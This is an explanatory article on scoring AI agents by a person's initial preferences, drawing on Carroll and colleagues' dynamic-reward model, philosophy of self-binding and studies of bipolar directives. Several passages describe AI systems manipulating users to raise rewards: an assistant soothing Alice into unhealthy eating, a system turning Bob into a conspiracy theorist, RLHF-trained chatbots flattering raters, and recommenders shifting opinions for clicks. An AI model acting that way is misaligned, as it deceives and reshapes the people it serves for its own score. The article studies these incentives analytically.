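# AI agents held to a person's initial preferences

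## What does it mean to score an agent by a person's starting preferences?

The initial-preference objective is a possible goal for an AI system that serves one person over a long time. The system does as well as it can by the standards the person held at the start, even if the person later wants something else. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people want. Most alignment methods treat a person's wants as fixed, so they don't account for when the person held them. That timing matters for an assistant or a companion chatbot that talks with the same person for years.

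*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant would refuse if it followed her initial preferences and place the order if it followed her present ones, and neither choice is obviously right. The assistant may also have contributed to her change of mind, for instance by soothing her worries about her health because she is easier to satisfy when relaxed.

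### Agents, policies and rewards

The vocabulary for this problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a high score. The agent is whatever makes the decisions. At each step $t$, it faces a state $s_t$, meaning everything about the situation that bears on the decision, and takes an action $a_t$. The world then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, after which the agent receives a number called the reward. This notation follows *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025).

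The reward function, $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, is the rule that produces the number. In a video game, it can be the points on the screen. For an assistant, it has to stand for what the user wants, so that a reply the user would welcome gets a high number and an insulting one gets a low number. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule for what the agent does in every situation. The horizon, $H$, is the number of steps whose rewards count toward the agent's total score.

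States, actions, the odds of moving from one state to another and a reward function together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. The best policy in an MDP is the one with the highest expected total reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over everything that might happen when the agent follows policy $\pi$. Many versions of the formula shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but Carroll and colleagues leave it out and count every step up to the horizon equally.

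The horizon matters a good deal. At a horizon of one, only the next reward counts. At a longer horizon, a policy can take a step with a low reward now in return for higher rewards later, and one way to get higher rewards later is to change the person who gives them.

### A model in which the person can change

An ordinary MDP has a single, fixed reward function, so it cannot represent preferences that change. Carroll and colleagues therefore extend it to a dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, which has a family of reward functions $R_\theta$, one for each value of $\theta$. Here $\theta$ is the person's preference state, meaning whatever in them determines how they would judge the agent's actions at a given time. (The paper calls it the "cognitive state", since it can include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences.) The person's initial preference state is $\theta_0$.

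The transition function, which gives the odds of what comes next, now covers the world and the person together:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The agent's action $a_t$ stands among the inputs, so the agent's behaviour can affect what the person will want at the next step.

Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function, $R_\theta$, as whatever the best available technique for learning rewards from people produces when applied to that person as they are now. Applying it to the same person decades later would probably produce a different result. The definition is practical but loose. Current techniques cannot separate a lasting preference from a passing mood, a mistaken belief or a weakness for clickbait, so a change in any of these may show up as a change in $\theta$. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to say someone's preferences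 had changed merely because they had learned a fact, but they let the learning technique determine what counts as a change in preferences. A record of someone's initial preferences may therefore include their initial mistakes.

The same person can now assign different rewards to the same event at different times, and the model doesn't specify which reward to use. Treating $\theta$ as part of the state and writing a single reward function that takes it as an input doesn't remove this choice. A step begins in preference state $\theta_t$ and ends in $\theta_{t+1}$, so the designer still has to decide whether to evaluate it by the preferences in one of those states or in some other state. Carroll and colleagues prove that, whatever the designer chooses, the choice turns the DR-MDP back into an ordinary MDP, provided that the state includes the whole history so far.

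### Two ways of adding up

Perhaps the most natural decision is to let people judge each moment as they live through it. This gives the real-time objective, written out here step by step:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)\right]$$

The initial-preference objective (the "initial reward" objective in the paper) puts $\theta_0$ in place of every later preference state:

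$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_0}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_0}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)\right]$$

The two formulas differ only in the subscript on each $R$. With a horizon of one they are identical, because the only step happens at the start. Over longer horizons their values can differ by an arbitrarily large amount.

In the second formula, $R_{\theta_0}$ has to score situations the starting person has not reached, including ones in which they have changed and would disagree with the score. Alice's original request is an example, since it covers what the assistant should do when she no longer wants to eat well. The person's preferences still change under the initial-preference objective. Their later preferences aren't used to score the agent, but they can affect its score indirectly, because a person who wants different things will act differently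 and so change which states the world ends up in.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example shows how much the subscript can matter. An AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Whatever state Bob is in now, exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing leaves him in his natural state at the next step. Natural Bob dislikes the material and would not want it even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob always wants it. Their reward functions are as follows.

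| Who judges | System does nothing | System influences Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Suppose Bob starts out natural and the horizon is three steps. If the system influences him at every step, he is natural for the first step and influenced for the second and third.

| Objective and policy | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
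| Real-time, influence | −100 | +100 | +100 | 100 |
| Real-time, do nothing | +10 | +10 | +10 | 30 |
| Initial-preference, influence | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Initial-preference, do nothing | +10 | +10 | +10 | 30 |

Under the real-time objective, the system should turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which scores 100, rather than leave him alone, which scores 30. The best mix of the two actions, waiting one step and then influencing him twice, scores only 10. Under the initial-preference objective, the system should leave him alone, because that scores 30 and turning him into a conspiracy theorist scores −300.

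Under the real-time objective, whether constant influence beats inaction depends on the horizon. Over $H$ steps, constant influence scores $100(H-2)$ and inaction scores $10H$. Inaction is better at two steps, by 20 to 0, but influence is better at three, and at ten it leads by 800 to 100. (One appendix table in the paper lists influence as optimal at every horizon, which contradicts both these numbers and the paper's main text.) Under the initial-preference objective, constant influence scores $-100H$, so it gets worse as the horizon grows.

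A defender of the real-time objective might reply that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that the total of 100 means something only if a point from influenced Bob is worth the same as a point from natural Bob, and it is unclear what would make that true. Natural Bob could try to protect himself by objecting more strongly when the horizon is longer, but influenced Bob could raise his numbers in response, and this escalation would never end.

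They also construct a case in which the real-time objective favors influencing a person who would prefer inaction both before and after being influenced. In the initial state $\theta_0$, the person assigns 5 to inaction and 0 to influence. Once influenced, the person assigns 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. The preference for inaction is equally strong in both states, but the influenced person scores each action 20 points higher. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so a real-time agent should choose the second plan. The initial-preference objective avoids this result because it scores every step with the person's initial reward function, which gives 15 to inaction and 5 to the other plan.

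The initial-preference objective protected Bob only because he started out natural. Had he started out influenced, the same formula would have the system keep him that way, a problem discussed in a later section. Carroll and colleagues call cases like Bob's normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. They also use the same numbers in a more benign example, about an AI personal trainer and a tired woman, so we cannot tell from the numbers alone whether a given influence is welcome.

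### What counts as influence

So far "influence" has been the name of a button the system can press. Real agents have no such button, and a general definition needs some picture of what the person would have been like without the agent. Carroll and colleagues assume that there is an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the agent does nothing at every step. The person's preferences may still move under this policy, as they would with age, new friends or boredom. How they move, expressed as a probability for each possible path $\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1}$, is the inaction baseline. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it makes those probabilities different:

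$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an influence incentive when every best policy under it influences the person in this sense. Over three steps, Bob's baseline is to be natural throughout. The best real-time policy makes him natural for one step and influenced for two, so the real-time objective creates an influence incentive. Over two steps, the best real-time policy is to do nothing, so it creates none. If Bob starts out natural, the initial-preference objective creates no influence incentive over any number of steps.

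The definition of an influence incentive is broad. An agent that keeps someone's preferences exactly as they were has influenced that person if those preferences would otherwise have changed. The agent's aims are also irrelevant. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards an agent purely for behaving at random. The score doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, but there is still an influence incentive if random behaviour happens to alter how those preferences develop. The term therefore covers both instrumental change, which the agent brings about because it raises the score, and side-effect change, which results from the agent's actions but doesn't affect the score. Calling the second an "incentive" stretches the word, since the definition is closer to a prediction that the person's preferences will develop differently if the training succeeds.

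In another respect the definition is strict, because there is an incentive to influence the person only if every best policy influences them. If even one best policy does not, there is no incentive by this definition, though training might still produce one of the best policies that does.

The weak point is the inaction policy. Doing nothing is easy to picture for a robot arm but not for a video feed, which has to show something. Carroll and colleagues find several rival baselines in research on whether social media algorithms amplify certain content. The most common is probably a feed in reverse chronological order, but researchers have also used random recommendations, a different recommender system and no platform at all. The same feed might count as influencing its users under one baseline but not another. In their own example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news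 as inaction, and they admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

The choice of baseline can matter in practice. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a randomised study from before the 2018 US election in which people lost access to Facebook. They followed the news less, their political views became less polarised and they reported greater well-being. A study that only compared two ways of ordering the feed could miss effects like these, because everyone in it would still be on Facebook.

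Kanwal and Tran raise a more basic objection of their own, drawing on work in psychology and design. They argue that any system that structures an interaction makes some actions easier and others harder, and so affects what people come to want. Even asking people what they prefer can help form the preference. Their model separates the agent's actions from the interaction structure, meaning how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. The interface could therefore keep shaping what the user wants even if the agent did nothing. If Kanwal and Tran are right, no version of a deployed system is neutral, and the closest thing to a true inaction baseline is a world in which nobody built it. Nobody can directly observe what that world would be like for someone who already relies on the system.

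Carroll and colleagues accept that the inaction policy is hard to pin down, but defend it as a theoretical tool. They add that when nobody can say what inaction would be, there is more reason to be careful about influence. That seems a reasonable defence for a toy model like Bob's, where inaction is one of two options. For a real assistant, anyone who claims that it does or does not influence its user should say what baseline they are comparing it with.

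### Which training methods come close

Some existing systems roughly follow the real-time objective. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning usually take engagement, such as clicks, as their reward, and each click reflects what the user wants at the moment of clicking. Carroll and colleagues therefore class these systems as roughly real-time. They classify other training methods in the same way, by asking whose judgement determines the reward and when that judgement was made. They describe these matches between training methods and objectives as informal.

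A developer can implement the initial-preference objective in two phases. The first is to learn a reward model, a program that predicts how a person would rate the agent's behaviour. The second is to use reinforcement learning to train an agent to score well on that model over long interactions. In the paper's example, the developer of a therapy chatbot for a man called Charlie learns his current preferences, freezes them in a reward model and trains the chatbot over simulated conversations of many turns. The model scores every turn by the preferences Charlie had when the developer asked him, as in the formula with $\theta_0$. The formula describes this procedure accurately only if the asking did not itself change Charlie in any way that matters, and Kanwal and Tran's evidence suggests that it sometimes will.

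One part of this method, training over long interactions, is already in use. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes training an agent over complete conversations with a simulated user, a model whose parameters stay frozen throughout. But the agent is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, and a frozen simulator is not a fixed record of what one person wanted. To train the agent on a person's initial preferences, a developer would have to base the rewards on such a record.

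Another route is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the developer watches someone demonstrate a task, infers the reward function that best explains the behaviour and trains an agent to maximise it. This comes close to the initial-preference objective if the demonstrations express the person's preferences at the start and giving them does not alter those preferences. Kanwal and Tran summarise such methods as favouring the early preferences that people reveal in demonstrations. A related method infers what people want from how they have already arranged their surroundings. It is less clear which preferences count as initial in this case, because a room may reflect several years of conflicting wishes.

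All these matches depend on three further assumptions. Because developers in practice pool feedback from many people, the agent must have enough information to tell one preference state from another. People in the same preference state must change in the same ways, and the training must cover the range of people the agent will later interact with. Where these assumptions fail, the learned reward function blends the preferences of different people at different moments. It is still a fixed target, but it may not match any actual person's starting preferences.

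Ordinary chatbot training fits the initial-preference objective less well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people usually compare alternative replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce replies that the reward model rates highly. If each reply counts as one step, the horizon is one step, so the initial-preference and real-time objectives are the same. The training doesn't tie the fiftieth reply of a conversation to what the user wanted at the first. In use, the chatbot treats each message as a new task and tries to give a good reply to the person as they are by then.

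If a step is instead a single token, the word or word fragment a chatbot produces at a time, then a reply is a long series of steps, and the rater judges it after reading to the end. Carroll and colleagues consider RLHF in this case closest to a final-reward objective, which uses the preferences at the end, $\theta_H$, in place of the initial preferences, $\theta_0$. They suggest this helps explain why chatbots flatter people, since a reply can earn a high rating by winning the rater over along the way.

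The available training data also make this scoring difficult. *MUSIC* (2025) reports that the standard datasets for training reward models on longer conversations mostly contain pairs that differ only in the final turn. The initial-preference objective needs a score for every step, but a reward model trained on such data has few examples of conversations that are better or worse throughout.

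## Why would anyone want to be held to earlier wishes?

Alice asked her assistant to refuse any later request she made for unhealthy food. There are two arguments for letting the assistant hold her to that initial preference. The manipulation argument is that the assistant should get no credit for making Alice easier to please. The self-binding argument is that Alice foresees a weakness in herself and wants help resisting it.

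### Protection against the assistant

In the version of the story where the assistant soothes Alice's worries, Carroll and colleagues suppose that a developer trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. Soothing her achieved this better than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant ignores her original request and supports an unhealthy eating routine. Alice ends up content and free of guilt, and she approves of what the assistant did, though the outcome might have horrified her at the start.

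The assistant has succeeded if it is scored by later Alice's preferences, but if it is scored by her initial ones, every unhealthy meal counts against it, however happy she is later. Changing her may still raise its score indirectly, but her lower standards don't raise it by themselves.

The same would be true of any fixed standard. A developer could score the assistant by a doctor's dietary guidelines, and Alice's later contentment would again add nothing to its score. Carroll and colleagues include an objective of this kind in their comparison, which they call "privileged reward". The designer picks one reward function as correct and applies it to every step. The manipulation argument is therefore a reason to fix the target, but not a reason to choose Alice's own wishes as the target, or her wishes on one particular day. A defender of the initial-preference objective also has to show that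 her earlier wishes have some authority over her later ones.

### Ulysses and the planner who changes course

The classic example of someone who wants to be held to an earlier wish comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore his pleas until the ship has passed. He knows what the song will do to his judgement and roughly how long the effect will last, and he expects to be glad afterwards that they kept him tied up.

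The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, took a passage from this story as his epigraph and worked out why people might need such ropes in ordinary life. He imagines someone who has to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time. At date $\tau$, the person values a plan $C$ at

$$\Phi_\tau = \int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\, u[C(t), t]\, dt$$

Here $u$ is the satisfaction from consuming $C(t)$ at date $t$, and $\lambda$ is a weight that depends on how far that date is from the present. As time passes, $\tau$ moves forward and every future date gets closer, so the weights shift. Strotz proves that the person confirms the original plan at every later date only if $\lambda$ changes at a constant rate, so that $\lambda(t) = k^t$ for some constant $k$.

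Suppose someone gives a weight of 1 to this year, 0.5 to next year and 0.4 to the year after. In 1956, this person gives 1957 and 1958 weights of 0.5 and 0.4, a ratio of 1.25 to 1. In 1957, the weights for those years become 1 and 0.5, a ratio of 2 to 1, so the person spends more in 1957 than planned. If the weights were 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the ratio would be 2 to 1 in both 1956 and 1957, and the person would keep to the plan. Economists call the first pattern dynamic inconsistency. Shefrin (2025) applies the term both to people who keep procrastinating and to people who abandon their plans about which risks to accept.

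Strotz describes two sensible responses for people who know this about themselves. They can choose the best plan among those they will actually follow, or they can precommit by removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it. As evidence that people pay for precommitment, he points to insurance policies and Christmas savings clubs with returns too low to justify them otherwise. He also mentions taking his own salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, though he could have used the interest. These anecdotes suggest a demand for restraint, but Strotz gives no figures for how many people choose such schemes or whether they end up better off.

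Strotz's argument is also limited because his model assumes that nothing changes but the date: the person's tastes don't change unexpectedly, and the person learns nothing new. He says people don't bind themselves more often because they are unsure about their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their options open. So this case for binding Alice gets weaker the more likely she is to change in ways she can't foresee.

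Strotz was also wary of commitments that start at once. He would trust a man in the mid-1950s to divide his money between 1960 and 1970, since neither date is close enough to tempt him, but he worried about decisions that bring pleasure now but drawbacks later. By this test, Alice is well placed to give instructions after a visit to the doctor, with no fast food in sight, while someone setting up a companion chatbot late on a lonely night is not. The initial-preference objective would hold both of them to what they wanted when they gave their instructions.

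### Parfit's Russian

Some people want protection against losing their ideals, a far deeper change than a moment of temptation. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise to refuse consent even if he later begs for it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. His ideals do fade, and he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

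Parfit distinguishes this case from one in which a smoker asks a friend never to give him cigarettes. The friend may ignore the smoker's later pleas because addiction clouds judgement, and Parfit treats Ulysses the same way. But nothing clouds the Russian's judgement in middle age. Most of us believe that a person of sound mind can always release someone from a promise made to him, so the wife would seem to be free of her promise.

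Parfit suggests that she might still feel bound if she thinks the man releasing her is not the man she promised. On his account, what matters in personal identity is a set of psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character, which can be stronger or weaker. Where they become weak, we may speak of successive selves, as historians speak of Anglo-Saxon and medieval England. On this view, only the young socialist could release the wife, and he no longer exists. She is in a similar position to someone who promised to help a friend's children and whose friend has since died.

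Carroll and colleagues list Parfit's later book *Reasons and Persons* among the works that implicitly use something like the initial-preference objective. In the Russian's case, an earlier self has a claim that survives a clear-headed change of mind, though Parfit says only that his account of identity makes such a claim more plausible. The same account also supports the opposite view. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man was making decisions for somebody else, and Parfit finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves. He suggests the wife may feel she has obligations to two people, and he gives no rule for ranking them.

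The wife's promise also covered only one document. An assistant scored by the young man's reward function would favor the young man's preferences on everything, including what the older man reads and whom he sees. It would do this while serving the older man every day, even though he never asked for it.

### Advance directives in dementia

Hospitals face a version of this problem when a patient with dementia left instructions about her care before she became ill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a woman who identifies deeply with her intellect and asks doctors not to prolong her life if she develops Alzheimer's disease. Once she has the disease, she no longer cares about her intellect in that way. She enjoys gardening and music and may still have close relationships, so her present interests seem to favour keeping her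 alive.

The legal philosopher Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, is the best-known defender of the earlier wish. He asks why we should let people make decisions that seem bad for them. If the reason is that people usually know their own interests best, an advance directive deserves little weight, since nobody is a good judge of circumstances they have never experienced. Dworkin thinks the better reason is integrity, because autonomy lets people shape a whole life according to their own values. Someone who writes a directive is making this kind of judgement about the life they want to have led. Dworkin calls the right to have such a decision respected later "precedent autonomy".

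Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who, like Ulysses, gives orders in advance. He signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one out of weakness. If he then needs blood to survive and pleads for it, Dworkin says that doctors should give it to him, because his plea is a fresh exercise of autonomy. But if an accident has deranged him when he asks, and he will be appalled once he recovers, Dworkin thinks that giving him blood would violate his autonomy. Dworkin's answer depends on whether the man was capable of changing his mind, not on whether he will regret the transfusion. If he were competent when he pleaded, Dworkin says, we should give him the blood even if we were sure that he would regret it tomorrow.

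This reasoning has a gap. The case of the competent Witness shows that future regret is not enough to justify overriding someone's plea, but it doesn't show that overriding a deranged person's plea can be justified without future regret. The deranged Witness will recover and can then object to what the doctors did, whereas a woman with advanced dementia will not recover. Dworkin applies his conclusion about the Witness to her, though a critic would think this difference important.

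Dworkin later distinguished experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern what gives a life its meaning. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* gives the example of parents who give up sleep, an experiential interest, for the critical interest of raising their children. Dworkin holds that a directive expresses the critical interests of the whole person, and that these outweigh the pleasures of the final stage of life.

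The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska objects that Dworkin conflates two abilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he requires that people be able both to hold genuine values and to act on them. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may still care about her family but be too confused to work out what to do about it. By Dworkin's standard, she has lost her autonomy and her earlier wishes take priority. Jaworska holds that her present values still have authority, and that whoever decides for her should help put them into practice. An AI assistant could provide that help, so it is odd to use one to enforce the values she has given up. The practical difficulty with Jaworska's position is that somebody has to tell a value from a passing desire in a person who struggles to explain herself. Where a patient can no longer value anything, Jaworska's argument leaves the earlier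 wishes in place.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, who published a rebuttal of Dworkin in 1995, also sides with the patient as she is now. The most direct argument for this side in the encyclopedia is that a decision made today can affect only the patient's present and future, so it is hard to see how her past interests could bear on it. Taken strictly, this would also rule out keeping a promise to a dead friend, which most people think they should do. The argument is stronger as a point about who bears the consequences. It doesn't count against keeping Ulysses tied to the mast, because that serves his future interests as well as his earlier wishes.

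Parfit and Dworkin both give the earlier self a claim, but they make opposite assumptions about whether the later self is the same person. In Parfit's example, the Russian's wife remains bound because her husband has become, in a sense, someone else. Dworkin argues that a patient may bind her later self because she is still the same person, and he concedes that many of his conclusions would fail if she were not. He also lets any competent change of mind cancel the earlier wish. If Alice is thinking clearly when she orders fast food, the assistant would no longer be bound by her first request under Dworkin's principle, but it still would be under the initial-preference objective.

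### What people with bipolar disorder say

Some people know from experience that they can need protection from their own later decisions. Bipolar disorder involves episodes of mania and depression, often separated by long periods of good health. During an episode, a person may refuse treatment they would want when well. In a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, the person asks clinicians in advance to overrule that refusal.

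*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyses a 2017 survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. The 932 respondents who had a reported diagnosis and met the criteria said whether they thought it was a good idea for people to have a statement that their care plan should stand "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Of these, 719 (77%) answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes", 120 (13%) were neutral and 90 (10%) were against.

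Gergel and colleagues then studied the written reasons that 565 of these people gave. Of those 565, 82% were in favour, but neutral respondents were much less likely to give a usable reason, so 77% is the better estimate. The table shows how often each theme came up; an answer could contain several.

| Theme in the answer | In favour (463) | Ambivalent (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts my thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
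| My thinking when ill is still valid | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical benefits, such as getting treatment | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Problems with drafting or using the document | 14% | 97% | 51% |
| Loss of rights, respect or autonomy | under 1% | 19% | 40% |

Most supporters, then, thought that their decisions during an episode did not represent them, so they were not simply weighing risks. One opponent described mania as happy and productive and did not want a psychiatrist to treat it as damage. Others worried that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the document.

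The survey has clear weaknesses. Only 5.6% of the mailing list completed it (counting carers, who had a separate questionnaire), and people with strong views about advance planning were probably more likely to respond. Those who gave reasons were mostly white British women, and many had degrees. The question also opened with the claim that some people think such statements are a good idea, which may have encouraged respondents to agree. Support was lower when respondents were asked about their own directives. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports that 69% of the same sample wanted to include a self-binding clause.

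Far fewer people have signed one of these directives. The Netherlands has had legal provisions for them since 2008, but van Melle and colleagues report that completion rates have stayed very low and that clinicians rarely use the directives to provide compulsory care. Their interviews with seven service users, thirteen professionals and a policy expert suggest several reasons, including slow legal procedures and professionals not knowing that the option exists. Low take-up therefore doesn't prove that people don't want to be bound, but it does mean that most of the support comes from people who have only imagined having a directive.

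In *Ulysses looks back*, Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first case report of someone using such a document. Jessica, a woman in her fifties with bipolar disorder, completed hers in August 2021 and asked professionals to follow it even if she later objected. When she began to relapse, she still endorsed it. As her mania grew, she rejected it and said she had written it while depressed. The objection was plausible because her mood had dropped during the drafting, but the team had paused until she recovered. Doctors eventually detained her under the Mental Health Act. Almost a year later, when she was well, she again said that they should have followed the document.

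Defenders of binding need evidence like Jessica's approval after the event, because by then she had experienced both the directive and the detention. But she is one person, and the researchers chose her case partly because it showed self-binding so clearly. The directive also had a limited effect. At least 13 professionals dealt with her during the crisis, and only two mentioned using it to plan her treatment. She later changed the directive, asking among other things that the police come only if necessary.

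*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compares studies from Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Patients and professionals raised few worries about whether a past self may bind a present one, the question philosophers focus on. They worried more about practical problems, such as documents that were out of date or that nobody could find in a crisis. The paper also cites evidence that psychiatric advance directives reduce involuntary admissions, but that evidence covers advance directives in general, most of which contain no self-binding clause.

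### Which changes of mind this covers

The people in these studies were thinking of episodes that they had been through before, that would end, and that they recognised as illness once they were well. Most seemed to assume that a directive would take effect only when they could no longer make sound decisions about treatment. Gergel and colleagues contrast this with a proposal to enforce such directives even if the person can still make those decisions. The initial-preference objective is closer to that proposal, since it applies the starting preferences whatever the person's condition.

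We don't know why Alice orders fast food. If she does so in a manic episode of a kind she has had before, the evidence supports holding her to her first request. The support is weaker if she is merely tired and expects to regret the order in the morning. Strotz would see why she might want to be bound, but Dworkin would let her order, and the surveys did not cover ordinary temptation. She may instead have thought about it for a year and decided, perhaps more wisely, that she would rather enjoy her food than live a little longer. In that case, no survey result or case report here favours refusing her. Only an argument like Parfit's does, and few people would consider a taste for salads essential to who they are.

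An agent scored by Alice's initial preferences would treat all three requests alike unless those preferences already distinguished between them. Dutch law handles this by making people set limits in advance. As Scholten and colleagues explain, a self-binding directive there must state the circumstances in which compulsory treatment should start, the longest it may last and the conditions for ending it. An independent physician must also confirm that the person is competent to write it. Alice could set a similar limit by telling her assistant to refuse on the day she asks but to agree if she still wants the food a month later. The assistant would follow that limit only if the developer's record of her preferences included it.

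## Why does such an agent gain nothing directly from changing what the person wants?

The manipulation argument relies on the claim that if Alice's initial preferences determine the assistant's score, the assistant gains nothing just by changing her preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe and reject a stronger version, that an agent has no incentive to influence someone's preferences if its objective ignores changes in them. A short derivation shows what is right about the claim and which condition the stronger version omits.

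### Removing the person from the sum

Under the initial-preference objective, each step adds $R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ to the score. Given $\theta_0$, the total depends only on the states and actions, not on the later preference states $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$. Two policies that produce the same states and actions with the same probabilities therefore get the same score, even if they lead to different later preferences.

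That alone doesn't make the agent indifferent, because the person's preferences might help determine which states come about. Suppose they don't. The transition function then splits into a rule for the world, $P$, and a rule for the person, $Q$:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\; Q(\theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The preference state $\theta_t$ is an input to $Q$ but not to $P$. Suppose a policy chooses its actions based only on the world. The probability of a complete history is then the product, over all steps, of the probabilities of the agent's action, the next world state and the next preference state. The expected score is the sum over all histories of each history's total reward times its probability.

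The last preference state, $\theta_H$, appears only in the final $Q$. The probabilities of its possible values add up to 1, so it drops out of the sum. The one before it, $\theta_{H-1}$, now appears only in its own $Q$ and drops out in the same way. Repeating this back to the first step leaves

$$\sum_{\text{histories}} G_0 \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where a history is now just a sequence of world states and actions, and $G_0$ is the total reward that the starting person gives it. The rule for the person has disappeared. We could make the person as impressionable or as stubborn as we like, and every policy of this kind would keep the same score.

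What remains is an ordinary MDP over world states, which has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and the number of steps left. A policy that also depends on the person's current preferences, $\theta_t$, therefore can't do better. This derivation fails under the real-time objective because the reward depends on $\theta_t$.

Bob's example meets the condition because it has only one world state, which his preferences can't affect. The initial-preference agent left natural Bob alone because he scored each exposure to conspiracy theories at −100. Its score contained no separate penalty for changing him. Suppose instead that natural Bob finds the material harmless and gives exposure the same +10 as doing nothing. Over three steps, the initial-preference agent gets 30 whether it turns him into a conspiracy theorist or leaves him alone. The real-time agent gets 10 + 100 + 100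 = 210 for converting him and 30 for leaving him alone, so it gains 180 points by converting him.

### Drawing the argument as a diagram

Researchers often make this kind of argument with a causal influence diagram, a drawing of what affects what in a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one item to another means the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision comes from something the agent knows when it decides.

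The standard example, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) analyse in *Agent Incentives*, is a system that recommends posts and tries to maximise clicks. One arrow runs from the posts straight to the clicks, because some posts are more appealing than others. A second route goes through the user:

$$\text{posts} \;\to\; \text{later opinions} \;\to\; \text{clicks}$$

The designers want the system to use the first route only. To express the worry about the second, Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, an agent has such an incentive on a variable $X$ if its effect on $X$ makes a difference to its score. Formally, for every best policy $\pi^*$,

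$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D]$$

Here $U$ is the score and $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the agent knows when it decides. The term $U_{X_d}$ is the score the agent would get if $X$ took the value it would have had under some other decision $d$, while the agent's actual decision still had all its other effects.

Suppose a political post turns a moderate user into a partisan, and a neutral post changes nothing. A partisan clicks on the political post 80% of the time. A moderate clicks on it 50% of the time and on the neutral post 40% of the time. To maximize clicks, the system shows the political post. If the user saw that post but kept the opinions they would have had after the neutral one, the chance of a click would fall to 50%, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

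Everitt and colleagues remove this incentive by training a separate model of the user's original preferences and rewarding the system for the clicks that this model predicts. The political post now scores 50% whatever happens to the user's opinions, so changing those opinions does not change the score. This is a small example of the initial-preference objective. It works only if the model predicts what the original user would do. If its training data came from people who had already read a series of posts, the score would include the effect of those posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting how many clicks each post would receive if the system offered it individually.

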